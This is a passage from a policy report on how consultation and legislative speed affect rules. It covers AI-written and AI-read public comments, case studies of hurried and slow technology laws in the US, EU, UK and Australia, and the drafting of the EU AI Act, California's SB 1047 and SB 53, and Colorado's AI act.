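The researchers used the second group to separate the effect of being asked for an opinion from the effect of learning about the rule. About a year later, the association offered the firms a free visit from a chemical safety expert, who would advise them and judge how well they complied. The experts did not know what the experiment was testing.

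Of the 830 firms that took part in the second round, 38 per cent would not let the expert see the factory. Firms that had been able to comment were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the first group to let the expert in. Firms that had only received information were no more likely to do so.

Firms that could comment also complied more, meeting on average 40 per cent of the relevant clauses, compared with 36 per cent in the first group and 35 per cent in the second. After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, Malesky and Taussig estimated that being able to comment raised compliance by 5.5 percentage points.

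This result depends heavily on how firms that refused entry were scored. They were counted as meeting none of the clauses, on the reasoning that a firm that keeps inspectors out probably has something to hide. Firms that allowed a visit met 61 per cent of the clauses on average. A rise of 9.3 percentage points in access would therefore raise average compliance by about 5.7 points (0.093 × 61), even if no factory had become safer. The whole measured gain could come from firms being more willing to let the expert in.

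Malesky and Taussig tested how much the result depended on their assumption about firms that refused a visit. The gain remained statistically significant as long as those firms met no more than about 32 per cent of the clauses, and it vanished at about 60 per cent. They also ran a separate analysis of districts where nearly all firms allowed a visit, which avoids most of the problem of missing data. The estimated gain there was about the same size, but with 207 firms it was too imprecise to rule out chance. The experiment is good evidence that consultation made firms more cooperative, but weaker evidence that it made their factories safer.

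The gain seems to have come more from asking firms to comment than from any improvement their comments made to the rule. Only 28 per cent of the firms that could comment said anything specific enough for officials to use, and their comments led directly to three changes. The estimated effect grew when the researchers left out the firms that had made useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups.

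Firms that could comment also came to view their regulators more favourably. The share agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs rose from 50 to 73 per cent, compared with a rise from 52 to 69 per cent in the other two groups. This supports Waldron's and Tocqueville's argument that people are more willing to accept a law if the process treated them properly. The study goes further than Curry's survey experiments because it measured what firms did as well as what they said.

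The experiment could not have detected an improvement in the rule itself. All the firms faced the same final regulation, so if comments had made it clearer or easier to follow, compliance would have risen in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the gain. Malesky and Taussig thought both the original and final drafts were poor.

Making a rule easier to follow does not always improve it. The revised draft required welders to stay 15 metres from a chemical store instead of 20. More firms could obey that rule, but it may protect workers less. The draft also allowed basins for washing off chemicals inside the work area as well as just outside it, which probably helps both firms and workers.

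The results may not carry over to other countries. Small Vietnamese firms rarely had any say in regulation, and in this study a representative came to the factory and asked for their views. An American company that finds a notice in the Federal Register might not feel as consulted. The effect was strongest among small and medium-sized firms, so another chance to comment would probably do less to increase respect for a rule at a large AI developer that already talks to regulators every month.

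### Comments written by AI

Campaigns using automation and AI have submitted large numbers of recent comments on energy projects and environmental rules, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written.

AI could make participation more equal. Somebody who knows a subject but has never written to an agency can ask a chatbot to organise the argument and find the relevant section of the proposal. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) recognised this use in its guidance on how agencies should handle computer-generated comments. Cheap help with drafting should reduce the advantage of companies with lawyers if agencies respond to sophisticated writing, as Cuéllar found.

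A chatbot's help is less useful if it supplies the argument as well as the prose. Spangher and colleagues gave proposed rules to several language models and asked how the rules should change. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' feedback matched points that people had made. The models' criticisms were general, with fewer citations, fewer specific facts and no personal experience behind them.

Their feedback was also lopsided, overlapping with up to 68 per cent of the claims made by government commenters but as little as 26 per cent of those made by labour unions. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. A union member who lets a chatbot decide what to object to may therefore submit views that are not their own. An agency that tested a draft on a chatbot instead of the public would mostly get opinions close to the government's own.

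AI also makes mass campaigns harder to handle. Agencies use software that groups comments with similar text, and one agency used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. If a campaign used AI to write every letter differently, the software might find few duplicates. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that opponents of a rule might do this to slow an agency down, because officials have to look for significant points in every comment that seems new.

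H.R. 9643, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would have agencies label mass comments and would call for policies on posting and considering computer-generated ones. Labels would help people interpret comment totals. They are less useful for judging substance, because a comment written with AI may raise a valid objection, and an agency that discarded all such comments could lose in court.

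### Comments read by AI

At least seven agencies also report using AI to read comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as for, against or neutral on a proposal. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

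Sorting comments by sentiment is a strange priority, since an agency has to answer arguments, not count votes. A supporter of a rule may point out a fatal drafting error, and a tool that recorded only "supports" would miss it. Sorting comments into categories is more useful because it can help the agency send a technical objection to an engineer who can assess it.

Missing one comment can have serious consequences. Suppose the comments on a rule raise 100 significant points, and a tool has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one. If the errors are independent, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of catching all 100. Real tools may do worse. When Spangher and colleagues tested their own software on the FCC's net neutrality rule, it found 88 per cent of the matches between comments and replies that an earlier study had identified from the agency's citations. They think loose citations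 explain some of the misses.

Agencies already pay contractors to organise and summarise the comments in large rulemakings. Contractors also get tired and make mistakes, so the software should be compared with them rather than with perfection. A model can also read every comment in a file that no official would have time to finish.

The difference may matter most in court, where an agency has to show how it reached its decision. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. A judge can ask a contractor why a summary left out an objection, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Lee that people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

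## Technology statutes passed in haste and at length

Another way to judge procedure is to follow individual laws from introduction to result. The most useful facts about each are how long it took to pass, what scrutiny it received, what the courts did with it, how legislators later changed it and whether it achieved its aim. Some of the laws below are famous for passing quickly, though a few had more time or preparation than their reputations suggest.

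### The Communications Decency Act

In June 1995 the US Senate was debating a large telecommunications bill, mostly about competition in telephone and television services. Senator James Exon proposed an amendment making it a crime to send "indecent" messages to children over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where children could see it. The Senate adopted it by 84 votes to 16. It became part of the Communications Decency Act, one of the seven titles of the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996.

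In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the title containing the decency provisions with the other six, which committees had examined at extensive hearings. Members had added the decency provisions after the hearings ended or during floor debate. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a one-day hearing on "cyberporn" only after the Senate had voted. Senator Patrick Leahy complained there, "The Senate went in willy-nilly, passed legislation, and never once had a hearing". Nearly eight months separated Exon's amendment from the signing, so Congress had time for extensive hearings on the provisions but did not hold them.

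Twenty plaintiffs sued as soon as Clinton signed the act. A judge blocked the indecency offence a week later, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent and patently offensive material, leaving only the part that covered obscenity. The Court cited the lack of hearings as one reason to doubt that Congress had drafted the ban narrowly enough.

The trial court did much of the fact-finding that Congress had skipped. Of its 410 findings, 356 came from a statement that both sides had agreed to. The court found that people sending emails or posting in chat rooms had no effective way to tell how old their readers were. Credit card checks would have forced many noncommercial websites to close, and the government offered no evidence that a card or password would prove its user was over 18. The court also expected software that let parents block material at home to be widely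 available soon. Senators could have learned most of this by questioning a few engineers for an afternoon.

It is less clear that the evidence would have changed the vote. Some House members had already argued that parents could use blocking software and that the Senate's approach would lead to "a flood of legal challenges". In 1998, after a House subcommittee hearing, Congress passed a narrower law aimed at commercial websites, and the courts blocked it too.

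The same House members offered an alternative to Exon's ban, and Congress put both into the act. Their amendment, which also had no hearing of its own, became Section 230. Under it, websites are generally not liable for what their users post and can remove material without losing that protection. Section 230 was meant to help the internet grow and encourage companies to moderate what people post. The internet grew, but critics in both parties think the section protects companies that ignore harm. Congress narrowed it in 2018 to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking, but it is still in force.

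Neither the indecency ban nor Section 230 had a hearing, so the lack of hearings cannot explain why the Supreme Court struck down the ban while Section 230 has lasted 30 years. The difference probably comes from their content. The ban exposed speakers to up to two years in prison, which gave many of them a reason to sue immediately. Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits, and people who dislike that protection have few ways to challenge it in court.

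### Privacy laws in California and the EU

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in a week. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy law to voters in November 2018. He agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable substitute by 28 June, the last day he could do so. On 21 June legislators replaced the text of an old bill on internet providers with that of the new law. Both chambers passed it unanimously on 28 June, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that day.

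Legislators had a good reason to hurry. If voters had approved the initiative, which private citizens had written, the legislature would have found it hard to amend, whereas it could change its own statute fairly easily. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct would support passing the statute.

Legislators began correcting the act that September and passed more amendments in 2019. The state's attorney general held public forums and took written comments before issuing detailed rules, which took effect in August 2020, more than two years after the act passed. In November 2020 voters approved a further initiative from Mactaggart that strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. Most of the public consultation therefore came after the legislature had voted.

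The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, took years to pass. The European Commission consulted the public in 2009 and again in 2010–11, then proposed the regulation in January 2012. Members of the European Parliament put forward almost 4,000 amendments. The EU adopted the final text in April 2016 and gave organisations until May 2018 to comply.

The GDPR's text has needed less correction. The Commission first proposed changing it in 2025, nine years after its adoption. This may reflect careful drafting, but legislators may also leave flaws alone because changing an EU regulation requires agreement between the Parliament and most national governments. Long negotiation also failed to prevent a serious enforcement problem. In cross-border cases, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. Negotiators argued about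 this arrangement for years, but privacy groups and some regulators still found it too slow, and in 2025 the EU adopted a separate regulation to speed up such cases.

It is hard to say whether either law achieved its aim. Both give people the right to see and delete data that companies hold about them, and European regulators have imposed large fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. Those fines are evidence that regulators enforce the law, but they don't measure how much control people have over their data.

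The comparison also exaggerates the difference in preparation. Much of California's text came from the initiative, which Mactaggart and his advisers had developed long before that week in June. California's legislators could also look at the GDPR, which had come into effect a month earlier, and so could benefit from another legislature's deliberation despite their own haste.

### Emergency laws on phone records

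Data retention laws make phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, so that the police can ask for them. In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the directive behind many of these laws because it interfered too much with privacy. Three months later the British government said it needed emergency legislation to keep the records available. It introduced the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill on 14 July. The House of Commons completed every stage of the bill in one day, and it became law on 17 July.

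Two MPs challenged the act, and exactly a year after it became law the High Court ruled that its central section was incompatible with EU law. The EU court reached a similar conclusion about general data retention in December 2016. The act expired at the end of that month under a sunset clause that Parliament had included. It did achieve its immediate aim of keeping records available, and did so for more than two years.

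Parliament took much longer over the replacement, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Three parliamentary committees examined a draft before the government introduced the bill, and Parliament then spent nearly nine months on it. In 2018 the High Court found that parts of the Act's data retention rules were also unlawful, partly because officials could obtain records without approval from a court or another independent body.

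Ministers and MPs knew about the legal risk in 2014, because the EU court's judgment was the reason for the bill. More hearings could have helped MPs understand the judgment, but ministers wanted to keep the power and disputed how far the ruling went. Two more years of argument did not settle that disagreement.

Ireland took eight years to respond to the same ruling, then rushed its legislation. The government's own delay had created much of the urgency. The Gist's *National Surveillance, the Rush Job* (2022) describes how a parliamentary committee began examining an emergency bill before the government had published it. At one point members had two minutes left to propose amendments to a bill they had not seen. Phone companies warned of serious technical problems, and the justice department admitted that it had not effectively consulted them since the 2014 ruling. The newsletter's writer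 is the solicitor for the group that brought the original case, so he is hardly neutral, but the dates support his complaint.

### Australia's encryption and violent-video laws

Australia's 2018 encryption law allows police and intelligence agencies to ask, and in some cases order, technology companies to help them get access to encrypted messages. Riley (2019), in *Labor caves on social media laws*, describes the government and opposition rushing it through on the year's last sitting day. That description fits the final stage, but the government had already published a draft in August, taken comments on it and introduced the bill on 20 September. A joint parliamentary committee held several hearings. Ministers then pressed the committee to finish early, citing the risk of a terrorist attack over Christmas. The committee reported on 5 December, and Parliament passed the bill the next day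 with many government amendments that members had only hours to read.

The opposition wanted further changes but dropped its amendments so that the bill could pass before the holidays. Parliament therefore had little time to act on what it had learned from the hearings. In 2020 the country's independent monitor of security laws recommended that an independent body approve compulsory orders to companies. It is hard to tell whether the law achieved its aim, because counts of how often agencies use its powers do not show how many investigations would have failed without them.

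Four months later, Australia passed another law much faster. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack online, the government proposed criminal penalties for companies that did not quickly remove "abhorrent violent material". According to Riley, the bill reached the Senate after 9 pm on a Wednesday and passed within minutes. The House approved it the next morning. The opposition had received a copy on Monday evening, but other senators had not seen it before they voted. The opposition's legal spokesman called the bill "clumsy and flawed in many respects" but still voted for it.

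The Law Council of Australia warned that one of the statute's penalties, a fine based on a company's whole turnover, might be unconstitutional. The country's largest software company thought the wording could cover private email services. Both objections were about drafting, and a committee could have checked them in a few weeks. But an election was approaching, and neither main party wanted to look slow to respond to the attack.

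Just Security, a website on law and national security, listed similar cases soon afterwards. India's parliament passed amendments on website blocking and surveillance without debate within a month of the 2008 Mumbai attacks, although ministers had proposed some of the measures years earlier. France made it a crime in 2016 to visit terrorist websites regularly, and its Constitutional Court struck the offence down in February 2017. The government then reintroduced an amended version. Legislators already had the court's explanation of what was wrong with the first law when they passed the second, but the court struck that down too in December.

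### Australia's minimum age for social media

On Thursday 21 November 2024 the Australian government introduced a bill that would require social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The Senate sent it to a committee the same day and asked for a report by the following Tuesday. Submissions closed on Friday, and the requested length was one or two pages, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024). The committee held its only hearing on Monday and published 107 submissions, according to the first chapter of its report, *Introduction* (Parliament of Australia, 2024).

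Almost all the submissions raised concerns about the short consultation. In *Views on the bill* (2024), the committee said it had time only to summarise the main views from the written submissions and did not yet have a transcript of the hearing. Senator Canavan objected to pushing through such an unprecedented change so quickly (*Dissenting Report from Senator the Hon Matt Canavan*, 2024). The House passed the bill on Wednesday by 102 votes to 13, and the Senate passed an amended version on Thursday by 34 to 19, according to the British newspaper The Gazette. The House accepted the changes on Friday, eight days after the bill's introduction.

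The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* (2024) noted that both main parties supported the bill. The government therefore did not need to hurry to secure votes. A short delay need not have left children unprotected for longer either, because the platforms had a year to prepare before the law took effect. If they could have prepared in nine months, Parliament could have held a three-month inquiry and kept the same start date.

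Even the five-day inquiry affected the text. The committee recommended that platforms should not be able to force users to hand over identity documents, and the final law includes such a rule. But the rule makes it harder to check ages, and legislators had little evidence about the alternatives when they voted. A government trial of age-checking technology reported about nine months later.

Much of the detailed work came later. The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator, issued guidance on "reasonable steps" in September 2025, after consultations that summer. A later Senate committee wanted to postpone the start from December 2025 to June 2026 to give the government time to deal with implementation problems. The Australian Government (2026) replied that the industry had had a year to prepare. The government published its response to the original committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Social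 Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2026), on 18 June 2026, six months after the law took effect.

The early results are modest. Platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and over 310,000 more by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* (2026). One child may have several accounts, so the number of children affected may be smaller. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is a better guide because the regulator surveyed families before the law took effect and about 1,000 of the same parents and children three months afterwards.

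| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agreed that those without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. The children were several months older by the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law's effect may have been slightly larger than this drop. But there was no comparison group of children not covered by the law. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, though three months is a short time to look for one.

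Fewer children stopped using social media than lost their accounts. eSafety (2026) put the share of children using a platform, with or without an account, at 85.9 per cent before the law and 81.5 per cent afterwards. Continued use does not necessarily mean non-compliance, because the law restricts accounts and children can still watch videos without one. A study in the British Medical Journal found that 85 per cent of a group of young people still used restricted platforms. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) gives their ages as 12 to 17, but *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 12 to 15. The difference matters because the law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to have accounts.

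The most common reason children gave for still having their accounts was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2 per cent). Another 37.1 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2 per cent said the platform had wrongly estimated their age. Few needed elaborate workarounds. A longer inquiry might have led to a law that was easier to enforce, though it would not have made the platforms more willing to check ages. To win a penalty in court, eSafety has to show which steps were available to a platform, what they would have cost and which ones it took.

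On 29 June 2026 the government introduced a bill to strengthen the 2024 law, the clearest sign that the law was incomplete. The bill would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let eSafety demand information from app stores and age-checking companies as well as platforms. So (2026) reports in *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* that a Senate committee called the new powers "necessary to enable the eSafety Commissioner to effectively investigate compliance". If the committee is right, the regulator lacked basic powers from the start. A longer inquiry in 2024 could have asked the regulator what it needed.

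Maguire (2026) reports in *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry* that the House passed the new bill in two days, but the Senate sent it to an eight-week inquiry. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the bill but warned that the powers to demand documents could extend to parents and children, and suggested clear limits. The committee asked eSafety to use its powers proportionately and recommended passing the bill unchanged. It recommended fewer changes in eight weeks than the 2024 committee did in five days.

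The 2024 law also faces two constitutional challenges, from Reddit and from a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. The High Court heard them in November 2026, and Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) reports that a verdict will probably take months. Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill-targeted", while government lawyers listed seven risks to children from the platforms' design, such as addictive use and poor sleep. As in the American indecency case, much of the detailed argument over evidence came in court, after the legislature had voted.

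Later that month Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires platforms, games and chatbots to reduce foreseeable harms. In August senators complained that the bill had yet to reach Parliament, so Parliament took less than three months to pass it. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law*, reports that the government got it through the Senate by making a deal with the Greens the day before. The Greens' amendments raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, which is A$5 billion for a company with revenue of A$100 billion.

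### The atomic-energy bills of 1945–46

Two months after the atomic bombings of Japan, the US War Department wanted Congress to settle quickly who would control the technology. Its preferred bill, named after its sponsors Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, reached Congress on 3 October 1945. The bill would have created a powerful commission on which military officers could serve, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and all four witnesses supported the bill.

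Many scientists who had worked on the bomb travelled to Washington to lobby against the bill. The committee reopened its hearings for one more day, then approved it with few changes. But President Truman's support weakened, and the bill never reached a vote in the full House.

A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, held hearings between late November and early April and visited nuclear sites. In December McMahon introduced his own bill, which put atomic energy under civilian control, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The bill took just over seven months from introduction to signing, slightly less time than the indecency provisions that Congress passed without a hearing.

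The hearings on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 helped to make civilian control the central question, and civilians have run the programme ever since. But other parts of the act lasted only eight years. The government owned all reactors and nuclear material, and officials could share almost no information with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. In 1954 Congress rewrote the act to let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and to allow more cooperation with allies.

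The act was rewritten partly because circumstances had changed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the United States had less of a secret to keep, and nuclear power stations had become a realistic prospect. No witness in 1946 could have been sure of any of this. But the break with Britain resulted partly from missing information. Roosevelt and Churchill had made a secret wartime agreement to cooperate, and because officials were still keeping it secret, the senators writing the bill did not learn of it in four months of hearings. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that the act would not have passed in that form if the senators had seen the agreement.

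In February 1946, while the hearings were under way, news broke that a Soviet spy network had obtained atomic secrets through Canada. The committee tightened the bill's secrecy rules that spring. The longer process gave senators more time to learn, but it also exposed the bill to events that made them more cautious.

### The cases side by side

| Law or bill | Introduction to enactment | Scrutiny beforehand | Courts | Later changes | Aim met? |
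|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Johnson atomic bill (1945) | Never passed | Two days of hearings | None | Replaced by the 1946 act | Never tested |
| US Atomic Energy Act (1946) | 7 months | Hearings over four months | Not struck down | Rewritten in 1954 | Civilian control yes, secrecy only briefly |
| US indecency provisions (1996) | 8 months | No hearing before the Senate vote | Struck down in 1997 | Narrower 1998 law, also blocked | No |
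| Section 230 (1996) | 6 months | No hearing | Still in force | Narrowed in 2018 | Growth yes, moderation disputed |
| UK data-retention act (2014) | 4 days | Almost none | Central section unlawful in 2015 | Expired and replaced in 2016 | For about two years |
| EU GDPR (2016) | 4 years 3 months | Two consultations, long negotiation | Still in force | Enforcement rules added in 2025 | Unclear |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | 9 months | Three committees studied a draft | Partly unlawful in 2018 | Amended after the ruling | Largely, with limits |
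| California privacy act (2018) | 7 days from the new text | A few days | Still in force | Amended in 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Unclear |
| Australian encryption law (2018) | 11 weeks | Draft, comments and hearings, cut short at the end | Not struck down | Official reviews urged changes | Unclear |
| Australian minimum age (2024) | 8 days | One-day window and one hearing | High Court heard challenges in November 2026 | Stronger powers proposed in 2026 | Partly |

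The laws took from four days to over four years to pass, but how long a law took is a poor guide to how much scrutiny it received. The atomic energy law and the indecency ban took about the same time, yet Congress held four months of hearings on the first and none on the second. Researchers who sorted these laws by speed alone would group the two together.

Courts found three of the laws at least partly unlawful, although one of the three had received a great deal of legislative scrutiny and the other two almost none. All three restricted speech or required companies to keep records about people, and courts examine such laws closely however legislators pass them. Governments tend to hurry laws about terrorism and children, so hurried laws are more likely to be of this kind. Given this selection problem, ten cases are too few to separate the effect of haste from that of the subject.

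Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people who write about haste remember the failures. Suppose a country passes 100 hurried technology laws and 100 slow ones, and 20 in each group fail. A writer collecting lessons about haste might notice all 20 hurried failures but only eight of the 80 hurried successes. The failure rate in that collection would be 71 per cent (20 out of 28), although hurried laws failed no more often than slow ones. The Just Security list has this bias, since its author was looking for laws that had caused problems. The table is less one-sided but is still biased, because people rarely write about hurried technical amendments that worked.

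A single case can disprove a claim that allows no exceptions. Section 230 shows that a clause can last without hearings, and the Investigatory Powers Act shows that thorough scrutiny does not guarantee survival in court. Cases can also show whether anyone could have pointed out a particular flaw before the vote. The problems with checking ages online were known in 1995, and in 2024 Australia's regulator could probably have said which powers it lacked. British ministers already knew about the ruling that undermined their data-retention act, so a hearing would have told them little. Few people in 1946 could have predicted how soon private companies would want to build reactors.

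A fairer test would cover every technology law that one parliament passed over a decade, with the parliament and decade chosen before anyone looked at the results. Researchers could record the same facts about each law, including the obscure ones. They would still need to account for differences in subject and in how much the parties disagreed, but they would know how often hurried laws turn out fine.

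## How procedure has shaped AI laws

Most AI laws are too new to compare in this way. Courts have ruled on few of them, and several of the most important duties have not taken effect yet. But governments usually published a draft first, so researchers can compare it with the final text and try to find which step produced each change. Some changes correct errors and others weaken rules, and people who disagree about AI will often disagree about which is which. One test is whether a supporter of the law's aim would have wanted the change.

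### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Models with many possible uses had no obvious place in this scheme. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal had no provisions on such models because few people had heard of them, and the first calls to regulate them came in August 2021.

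National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were the first to propose rules for general-purpose AI. Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and added an article on these systems that left their developers largely free of duties. France took over in 2022 and proposed giving the developers some of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

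The European Parliament went further in June 2023. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares its definition with the French one. The French text covered systems that the provider intended to perform general functions, such as recognising speech or answering questions, so a developer might have escaped it by describing its product narrowly. Parliament's text covered any system that people could adapt to many tasks it was not designed for. Parliament also wrote separate duties for foundation models, the large models that many other products run on.

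Parliament and the Council held trilogues on the AI Act in June, July, September, October and December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. In November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models. The deal of 9 December kept binding duties but made them lighter. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Parliament approved the text by 523 votes to 46, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, and the EU signed it into law in June 2024.

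The long procedure corrected a real omission in the Act. If the Act had taken 17 months, the 2019–24 average for laws agreed at first reading, the EU would have finished it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. It would probably have had only light rules for the models that now cause the most concern. But the stages of review only partly explain the correction. The Council spotted the gap a year before ChatGPT's release, and its first response was close to an exemption. Legislators wrote serious duties after millions of people had started using ChatGPT.

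The extra time also delayed enforcement. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules have taken even longer. Companies can most easily show that they comply with them by following official technical standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026.

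In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules and amend several others. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the Commission ran a four-week call for evidence but made no separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Parliament and the Council finished the law in under eight months, compared with almost 38 for the AI Act. Liberties, a civil liberties group, described the process as one of the fastest for a digital law in a decade. The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

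| Subject | Commission's proposal (2025) | Final text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Rules apply six months after standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | Rules apply on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Rules apply 12 months after standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | Rules apply on 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that companies themselves judge not to be high-risk | No need to register them | Companies must register them, with fewer details |
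| Teaching staff about AI | Governments and the Commission promote it | Companies must take steps to support it |
| AI in machinery | No special treatment | Mostly moved to separate machinery law |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | Not covered | Banned from December 2026 |

The clearest correction was to the registration rules. The AI Act lets a company decide that its own system is not high-risk, even in a sensitive area, if the system does only a minor task. The campaign group European Digital Rights points out in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that without a public register, regulators would not necessarily know which companies had exempted themselves. The EU's data protection authorities and consumer groups also objected. Parliament's two lead committees put a simplified duty to register back into the bill, according to the European Parliamentary Research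 Service (2026), and it survived the negotiations. The committees thus corrected a mistake in a bill that the Commission had prepared in a hurry. The correction was only partial, because companies no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system.

Legislators added the ban on sexual images after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of them in early 2026. EDRi calls the addition rushed and notes that the AI Act already had a process for updating its list of bans. But the drafting looks careful, because the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains how the ban treats cartoons, medical images and general image generators with reasonable safeguards, the kinds of cases a committee would want to settle.

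The same negotiations weakened the rules on machinery. EDRi says industry and the German government pressed hard for this, and that it became the main dispute in the final talks. It worries that machinery law is not designed to deal with problems such as biased decisions or the monitoring of workers. EDRi is not neutral, since it wanted Parliament to reject the whole bill, but the final law does amend the machinery regulation, which the Commission's proposal did not.

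The postponement is harder to classify. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". EDRi thinks the Act was already too weak, and fears that companies will now try to reopen any rule before it applies. Neither thinks the extra time solved the underlying problem. Since missing standards were a major cause of the delay, more hearings in 2022 would probably not have prevented it. The delay may also have a permanent effect, because systems already on sale before December 2027 can avoid the high-risk duties unless the developer substantially modifies them. This gives companies a reason to release products early.

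### California's second attempt

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes such as attacks on power grids. The Assembly's appropriations committee made the most important amendments in August. It dropped a proposed new regulator, removed criminal penalties for false safety statements, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had happened. The AI company Anthropic had asked for similar changes.

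The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had found that agencies favour sophisticated comments. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and finished the report in June. It recommended more openness about safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment. Wiener wrote several of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

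| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
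| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The extra year did not deal with Newsom's stated objection. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test limits most of its duties to even fewer developers. The main effect was to replace duties that many companies had fought with duties they could accept, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Supporters of SB 1047 would call that a weakening, but the veto had left them with no law, and the expert group gave them something to build on. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

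### Colorado postpones its act twice over

Colorado acted faster. Legislators introduced a bill on AI discrimination in April 2024 and passed it four weeks later, on the last day of their session. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

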